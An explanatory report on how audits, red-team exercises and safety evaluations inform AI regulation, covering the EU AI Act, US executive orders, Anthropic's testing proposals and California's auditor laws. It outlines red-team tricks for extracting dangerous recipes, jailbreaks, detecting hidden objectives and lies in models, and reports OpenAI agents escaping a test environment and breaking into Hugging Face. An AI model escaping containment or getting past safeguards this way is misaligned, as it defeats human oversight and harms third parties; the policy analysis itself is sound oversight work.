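# How Audits, Red-Teaming and Safety Evaluations Inform AI Regulation

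## What the tests are and how their results reach regulators

Audits, red-team exercises and safety evaluations are three ways of finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves, and governments use evidence from all three when they write rules for AI. They need this evidence because nobody can tell how a modern AI model will behave by reading its code. A chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, a program with billions of numerical settings produced by training on enormous amounts of text, and even its makers learn what it can do largely by trying it out. Companies therefore test their models before release and publish results. Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that regulators have begun to treat those results as their main factual basis for oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate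 them for "systemic risks". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of model testing, found that evaluations were also central to safety proposals in Britain and the United States.

People in the field use the terms "audit," "red-teaming" and "safety evaluation" loosely. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen recalls that when she started a governance lab at a civil society organization, one of the first questions she was asked was what an audit is. She worries that a legislature that requires "red-teaming" without specifying which activity it means can pass a law that changes nothing and still present it as protection.

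### Three tools, one chatbot

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public. In its published safety policy, the company promises that the chatbot will refuse to help anyone make explosives and that staff will investigate every reported failure within a week.

An audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of its developer, against a stated standard, law or claim. The auditor of this chatbot starts from the two promises. She reads the complaint log, checks how long staff took on a sample of cases, reviews the company's own test records and perhaps runs some tests herself. She reports that the chatbot refuses as promised but that staff missed the deadline in one case out of five. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as comparing a product's real behavior with clearly stated expectations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*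 (2024) adds that an outside audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, or nobody else can act on it. Testing may be a small part of an audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists test results as one type of audit evidence, alongside logs, documentation and deployment records.

Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to find a system's weaknesses by making it behave harmfully. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". For the chatbot, the company might give two chemists and three hackers a week to test it. They might pose as novelists, split one dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones, or switch languages partway through. If one of them gets a working recipe, they write down how they did it.

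A safety evaluation is a repeatable test that measures a model's dangerous abilities, its behavior or the strength of its safeguards. For example, a tester might send a chatbot 520 requests for help with explosives and score every answer by the same rule. If three answers contain usable help, the rate is 0.6%. The tester can then send the same requests to a new version and see whether the rate has changed. A fixed set of requests like this is called a benchmark. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes between evaluations of capability, which test what a model is able to do under any conditions, and evaluations of propensity, which test what it tends to do.

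Each tool gives regulators a different kind of fact. An audit yields a finding against a standard, so a weak standard is easy to pass. For example, a company that never committed to deadlines can't be found to have missed one. A successful red-team exercise shows that a failure exists. According to Kaur, if the procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harmful output by 1/ε, so a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred multiplies them by a hundred. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because a model capable of the harmful output can easily get through a week of attacks without producing it if the failure is rare.

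An evaluation produces the rate or score needed to compare two models or track one over time, though how much a clean score reveals about real use depends on how rare the harm is. The score also depends on the whole test set-up. Kaur points out that changing the prompts or the scoring rule changes the score even when the model stays the same.

These methods overlap in practice. Programs can now generate attacks automatically, and developers report the share that succeed as an "attack success rate", which looks like a benchmark score. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova and colleagues ask when such rates should count as measurements of safety. They cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. For example, a red team might find a trick that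 gets a dangerous recipe out of a chatbot. Engineers might then write five hundred variants of the trick into an evaluation, and an auditor might later check whether the company ran that evaluation before each release.

### Who runs the test, and what they can see

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, as Raji and colleagues describe it, a customer or someone the customer hires examines the product, usually to check that it meets the contract. A public agency buying facial recognition software, for example, might commission one to look for bias. A third-party auditor is at least ostensibly independent and typically works to standards set in advance. One example from Raji and colleagues is the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

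*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of the EU's audit rules, defines third parties more narrowly. It classifies any firm under contract to the developer, including the big accounting firms, as a second party, and only organizations without such a contract as third parties. A consultancy that a developer pays to test its chatbot is therefore a third party under the broader definition but not under this one. It is more useful to define third-party evaluators by control, as those that neither built the model nor answer to the company that did.

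Developers test their own models constantly. OpenAI has also brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing center (CAISI) test frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Journalists and academics probe products without permission. Raji and colleagues note that such work is not conventionally considered auditing, even though it has led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products.

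A tester's independence is a poor guide to what a test is good for. Bogen classifies assessments by how independent the tester is and how broad the question is, and uses New York City's Local Law 144 as an example. The law requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against one specific measure of bias. This narrow question makes results comparable across employers, but it also makes the audit poorly suited to finding forms of discrimination that the measure leaves out. A company's internal red team has little independence but a very broad remit, and when it tests a product before launch, there is still time to fix what it finds.

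What testers can learn also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also lets them examine the model's weights (its numerical settings) and activations (the intermediate results as it computes an answer), and train it further for a test. Grey-box access lies in between and might show the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* treats code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

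Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside testers need information and time as well as access to the model. Their main concern is false negatives, where a tester misses a dangerous ability that the model has. A tester with access only to the public product may end up measuring its filters. Testing a version that does not refuse requests gives a closer measure of the model's underlying ability. Evaluators also use tools, better prompts or extra training to draw out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. This takes time to do well, and Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does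 not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three levels, from black-box access with minimal information up to white-box access with comprehensive information.

More access helps some audits more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model's internals each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, tested across 1,650 small models built for the purpose, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than extra access. In another task, the developer might pass off the model's answer to a different input as the real one, and whether the auditor caught this depended on its access. When the auditor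 had to spot lies told by four large language models, access to a single layer of their internals gave most of the benefit.

These are laboratory simulations, two of them on toy models, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a real frontier audit. Still, it is believable that an auditor needs many answers if they can be trusted, and evidence beyond them if they can't. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team limited to black-box queries did not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

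### From a result to a decision

A test result supports a claim about risk only when combined with an argument about what it means. For the chatbot that gave three harmful answers out of 520, someone has to argue that the instructions it gave work, that a person could not have found them just as easily in a library, and that real users will ask in ways that resemble the test. This argument requires a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with the system and how. Brundage and colleagues report that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models, so outsiders often see the number without the reasoning needed to interpret it.

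The claim is also better supported for some dangers than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, describes robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that may come with future abilities, the evidence it describes comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

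The next step is to compare the result with a threshold, the level that triggers a duty or a decision. The company might have a rule against releasing any model that gives harmful help in more than 0.1% of test answers, and a result of 0.6% exceeds that limit. Legal thresholds often use a different quantity. Biden's 2023 order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), a figure that a developer knows even without a safety test. Compute thresholds like this one determine which developers have a duty, while thresholds of ability or risk determine which test results call for action.

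Someone with authority then has to decide whether to hold the model back, add a filter or release it anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts in early 2024, and they reported that evaluations do not always change company practice or release decisions. Bogen has seen findings dismissed as merely interesting, and recommends deciding what will follow from a result before anyone runs the test.

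*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) outlines what a government agency could do with a developer's report. The agency could evaluate the information, consult government experts in fields such as national security or public health, ask the developer for more details, and request or run further tests. It might then recommend a change to the rules, such as a new compute threshold.

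Test results can inform four kinds of policy decision, which require different amounts of evidence. A legislature drafting a law needs to know which dangers to address, and a single well-documented failure may be enough to put a subject on its agenda. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged this exploratory use the most workable of those its interviewees raised. Legislators can also overlook a subject they know too little about. Kolt and colleagues recall that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address foundation models, also called general-purpose models. Setting a threshold requires measurements across many models, because a threshold based on one model's score may cover none of its successors, or all of them.

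Deciding whether to allow or limit a release is more demanding, because the regulator needs results for the exact version being released, before the developer's planned release date. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked licensing and mandatory pre-release testing as the least viable use of tests, and said national regulators would need new powers, possibly including the power to block a release. To enforce a rule, a regulator must show that a particular company broke a particular requirement. Audits suit this task because they start from the requirement. Red-team findings and evaluation scores can support the case if they concern the version at issue. Small changes to a product, including further training by a customer, can override a model's safety features, so a test of the March version may show little about the one on sale in June.

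### How the results travel

The most public channel is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. Cards vary a great deal, and Brundage and colleagues found that some mention outside evaluators only in general terms and many leave out details of method. An audit report can have two versions, a full one for the company's board and sometimes a regulator, and a redacted one for everyone else.

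Confidential reports to an agency can include information that a company would never publish. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing this information according to its sensitivity. Details of upcoming training runs would go only to government, while red-team results, safety incidents and near misses would also go to other developers and independent experts. When government testers measure something themselves, they don't need the company to report it. Legislators sometimes hear from researchers at hearings, where witnesses can explain findings and members can question them.

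Incident reports start with something that has gone wrong in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as conditions that may lead to one. It compares 12 systems for reporting them. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models generally has to report it to each company.

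Legal definitions can also close off this channel. When OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the event did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. According to Goyal and colleagues, this is because the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

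### The American reporting duty and its end

For a little over a year, the United States made one of these channels compulsory. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect red-team results from developers of "dual-use foundation models", broad models capable of posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

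Developers had to report their test results, but the reporting provision did not set a minimum score for models or require an official to approve releases. NIST, the government's standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report results only from tests they had run, so a company that had run few tests had little to report. This interim requirement covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

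The department sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. That September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require confidential quarterly reports on the past three months and on plans for the next six. The department was concerned as much with military supply as with public safety. Officials wanted to know which models the defense industry could rely on and whether an adversary could turn one into a weapon.

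Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The revocation ended the mandate behind the quarterly reports. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a presidential letter to the Speaker of the House, reported the revocation to Congress that March. CIO Dive, a trade publication, later recounted that the administration had called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and hostile to innovation.

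Government testing continued after the reporting duty ended. Britain and the United States had each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by mid-2024 France, Canada, Japan and Singapore had bodies with similar mandates. The British institute is now the UK AISI, and the American one was renamed CAISI and then CAISSI. Both began with voluntary commitments from developers to let them test models. In 2026 Trump returned to the subject with Executive Order 14409, which CIO Dive called "a striking about-face". The order's framework is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their red-team results.

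## The case for requiring tests before release

Trump's framework lets companies decide whether the government tests their models. Advocates of mandatory testing think a developer should have to show that a new frontier model is acceptably safe before the public can use it, and that a government should be able to stop the release if the developer can't.

Supporters of required testing argue that companies know much more about their models than regulators do. By the time a company announces a model, its staff have worked with it for months and have seen it fail in ways that outsiders haven't heard about. A regulator starts on release day with the system card. If the law only punishes harm afterward, the regulator has to reconstruct what the company knew, usually from the company's own records. Requiring tests before release puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence, while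 the results can still affect the decision to release.

The argument also rests on harms that nobody can undo. A company can switch off a chatbot, but it can't take back a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, or a method for making a pathogen that a user has already copied. Fines and lawsuits work as long as the company can pay for the damage and money can repair it, but neither would be true of a pandemic. Advocates therefore tend to call for mandatory tests only for a few extreme dangers, since ordinary law can deal with problems like a chatbot's bad tax advice after release.

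### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up this position in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft.

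Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development that could accelerate the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests pointed to unacceptable risks, but only in these four areas and with protections against political favoritism. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also have to guard their model weights, regularly attack their own defenses to find holes, and report safety incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the plan as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

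Anthropic (2026) published the details the same month as its *Advanced AI Framework*. The duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for the four risks, publish a summary of the results, issue a system card with each major release and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the company's most capable models, question staff and publish a review that includes any points of disagreement.

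A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

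The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to limit the agency's power, including requiring it to go to court for each remedy and barring it from acting on its own view of the risk.

This is much softer than the aviation model. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Anthropic's framework doesn't require developers to wait for the evaluator's review before releasing a model, and the fourth ground concerns models already deployed, so a dangerous model could reach the public before it is restricted. Anthropic also says that policymakers could begin with a lighter-touch version. In his essay, Amodei asks for a check that models must pass before release, while the framework mostly describes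 a power to restrict them afterward. A legislator who likes the proposal would have to choose between the two.

Both documents go well beyond what Anthropic wanted two years earlier. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might someday help people make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It settled on transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and later backed disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic objected to a provision of SB 1047, a stricter California bill on catastrophic risks, that would have let the state penalize developers before any harm had occurred. It argued that best practice in AI safety was still a research question. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits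 probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

Amodei says that the evidence of danger has changed since 2024. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities convinced him that AI had become a matter of national security. That is a strong reason to want tests, but it does not show that the tests are ready. The framework itself describes frontier AI evaluation as a young discipline and says that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Amodei also reports that when Anthropic wrote a fixed list of requirements into its own safety policy, items that mattered little were very likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turned out not to be on the list. He gives this as a reason for his caution in 2024, but it applies just as well to a testing law passed now. To address this, the framework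 provides for an annual review of which developers the law covers and says that the list of risks is expected to change.

By November, Amodei was asking for more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, evaluators who work inside the company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with such a law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and agrees.

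Other groups hold similar positions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let government-approved private firms gradually take over the checking if a healthy market for it develops, as long as the government keeps the authority to act when they fail. American legislatures have been less supportive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

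### How far the aviation comparison holds

Under the certification rules for large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft has to be "extremely improbable", which regulators and engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't establish this rate, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft carries two that fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation works because pumps have been in use for decades and people have counted the failures.

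A chatbot's safeguards don't fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates together understates the risk. Suppose that a developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds one filter on what users type and another on what the model writes, and finds that each layer misses one dangerous request in a hundred. If the layers failed independently, only one request in a million would get through all three. But wording that disguises a request from the first filter has a good chance of getting past the second, and a person who wants the answer will keep changing the wording until it works. Aircraft designers deal mostly with weather, wear and human error, rather than with people looking for weak points.

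Aviation also has a long record of accidents to learn from. Investigators in most countries follow common rules under an international treaty, recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong. Regulators can then order a repair to every aircraft of that type. AI has only the patchwork of reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. None of the catastrophes that Amodei has in mind has happened, so nobody can check whether bad test scores predict them.

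Aircraft safety tests have clear pass criteria. An airliner's wing has to bear, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. A manufacturer has to show that a full cabin can empty within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. Two inspectors watching the same test would agree on whether the aircraft passed, but two evaluators testing the same AI model may not even get the same score. An aircraft certificate also covers a fixed design, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model, connect it to new software or loosen a filter in an afternoon, and someone has to decide which of these changes requires a new test.

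Certification has failed badly even with these advantages. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet. For AI, the episode supports the power to reverse a release more strongly than it supports confidence in tests before release. It also shows the risk of an agency depending on the manufacturer to understand the product, as people testing frontier models usually do today.

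The analogy with aviation still has some use, because aviation regulators also started without most of these methods and developed them while people were flying. But a law can't create what is missing just by requiring companies to pass tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that most of what a rival proposal from OpenAI needs to work, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, has yet to be built. Anthropic's plan needs these things even more, because a release can depend on the result, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one.

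### What the European Union already requires

The closest existing law is the EU's AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document "adversarial testing", the Act's term for red-teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need permission to release the model and, at least at first, judges the test results itself.

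A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and tests its models for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own list has automated research in place of manipulation. A signatory then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already known to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

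Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself when a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under a separate article, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU can therefore reverse a release, a power Amodei wants the United States to have, but it does not require an outside assessment before release.

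These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They come with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. A bill that two US senators introduced in September would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to about $91 million.

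The AI Office has begun with formal requests for information, and it sent the first on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and says they went to more than 30 recipients, with questions on safety, security and copyright. On September 11, a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and a Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

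Questions like these are the Commission's mildest tool, and it may not be able to use the stronger ones often. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, roughly one for every company that received a letter. Europe has also put the legal duty in place before finishing the testing methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk.

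### Who decides what counts as a pass?

The events of June 2026 in the United States show what can happen when a government blocks a model without an agreed standard. Two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government believed it knew of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market. It said the government's standard, if applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". FGS Global's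 *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported on June 26 that the two sides were discussing a common method for judging jailbreaks and that the models were still offline.

Opponents of mandatory testing can point to this as a preview. Red-teamers can nearly always find a failure, so an official with the power to block a model and no agreed pass mark can nearly always find grounds to block it. Advocates have a good answer on procedure, which is that the government blocked the models using export controls, without any testing law. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would have needed one of the four listed grounds, would have had to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and would have faced quick review by a judge.

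Requiring tests still doesn't establish what counts as a pass. Suppose an evaluator finds that 40% of novices complete a hazardous laboratory task with a model's help and 30% without it. No law or standard defines whether that ten-point difference is a pass. The criterion in Anthropic's framework is whether there is a "significant risk" of catastrophe, so in practice the result depends on the evaluator's opinion. Because companies may look for lenient evaluators, the framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The European code lets each company set its own limit. A third option is to accept any model that is no riskier than those already available, which is roughly how Anthropic defended Fable 5. However, even small increases in risk compound if regulators allow them. If each release is 5% riskier than the last, the accepted risk doubles in about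 15 releases.

### Delay, and harm before release

Testing takes time, which can slow an industry down. Later in the same essay, Amodei complains that new drugs typically spend seven to eight years going through American and European regulators, and he wants those agencies to speed up before AI-designed medicines overwhelm them. Tests of AI models take days or weeks, so the comparison with drugs overstates the likely delay. But shorter tests also find less, and a law that required a serious search for hidden abilities would have to allow much more than the few days outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

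Delay can also make people less safe. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access to it. A regulator who holds back a model that is good at hacking also keeps it from defenders, while rivals and criminals continue to use whatever they have. How much this matters depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a defender with early access can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology, which makes the case for waiting stronger for biological tests than for cyber tests, but his proposal treats the two alike. Giving vetted defenders access during the test period would remove some of the harm caused by delay.

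A check at public release can also come too late, as it would have when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment. The danger from automated research also arises mainly inside the company, where staff may use a model for months before customers see it. Anthropic's framework covers part of this gap by requiring risk reports to include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. But its definition of a reportable incident is close to the narrow one in California's law, and would probably also have excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

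### Capable models below the compute line

Every version of this proposal needs a rule for which models to test, and most use training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has made compute-based rules much harder to defend. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

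Biden's order and California's SB 53 both set their threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. A testing law with the same threshold would have exempted most of the year's Claude models. The EU and Anthropic's framework use 10^25, which covers more models, though how many more is unclear. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan's article as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post notes that the very largest Claude models may still have used more.

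Other measures taken early in training have the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 to 149. The test set-ups differed, so small gaps mean little, but a limit on loss alone would have let large improvements through.

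Replacing the compute threshold with one based on ability, as Anthropic's framework suggests for the future, is partly circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A workable compromise would be a low compute threshold that triggers inexpensive screening tests, with the full examination reserved for models that score highly on them. In the EU, the Commission can instead designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

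Anthropic's second condition, on revenue and spending, would exempt small developers. Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, and the exemption is a fair answer to that charge. But it would also cover a small company that used efficient methods to train a highly capable model and posted the weights online, and no agency could recall that model afterward.

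## The case for licensed independent auditors

Governments have few people who can do the testing that AI laws require. The European Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 staff for more than 30 companies. Agencies also compete for a small pool of experts with AI companies, which pay far more. Supporters of licensed auditors therefore want the state to decide what results it expects from developers and license private experts to check whether developers achieve them. Amodei's plan would similarly let authorized private bodies do the testing.

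In a 2026 letter to California legislators, the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network argued for a system in which the state sets goals for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and accredited experts verify that AI systems meet them (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information isn't enough for this verification, because companies have good reasons to keep many security details secret. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion.

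The usual model for licensed auditors is financial accounting. A company that sells shares to the American public has to hire an outside firm to audit its accounts every year. The government doesn't check the books itself. Since the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has registered the audit firms, inspected samples of their work and punished firms that did it badly. This lets a few hundred inspectors oversee the auditing of thousands of companies.

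The comparison with accounting is weaker for frontier AI than it looks. Accountants check figures against rules that took generations to develop, and they can ask a bank whether the money is there. There are also far fewer frontier developers than listed companies, so a government wouldn't need many testers to examine them all. The staffing argument applies better to the thousands of businesses that use AI to hire people, set prices or read medical scans. For frontier models, the better argument is that private firms can afford to hire the experts.

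### California starts with the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate AI auditors in California. Neither bill requires developers to undergo audits.

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that day, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. These audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law.

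To register, an auditor files paperwork and pays a fee but takes no examination. It lists any certifications it holds, the California laws it audits under and the standards it applies, and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. In 2025, the agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

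Each audit must end in a signed report to the client. The report covers the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the client follows its own safety protocols. It must also describe what the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access. This is one of the law's best provisions, because an auditor who spent three days with the public version of a chatbot must disclose that. But the law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

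Auditors may not take on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They may not audit systems they helped build, and individual auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit. People who had significant responsibility for the audited system as the client's employees in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both before and after an audit, but the final law requires only the first.

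Any violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the state attorney general, once the auditor has had a chance to fix or contest it. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This should bring accounting firms into the market quickly, although experience with financial audits doesn't teach them how to test language models.

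SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

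The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. They have to take account of six problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
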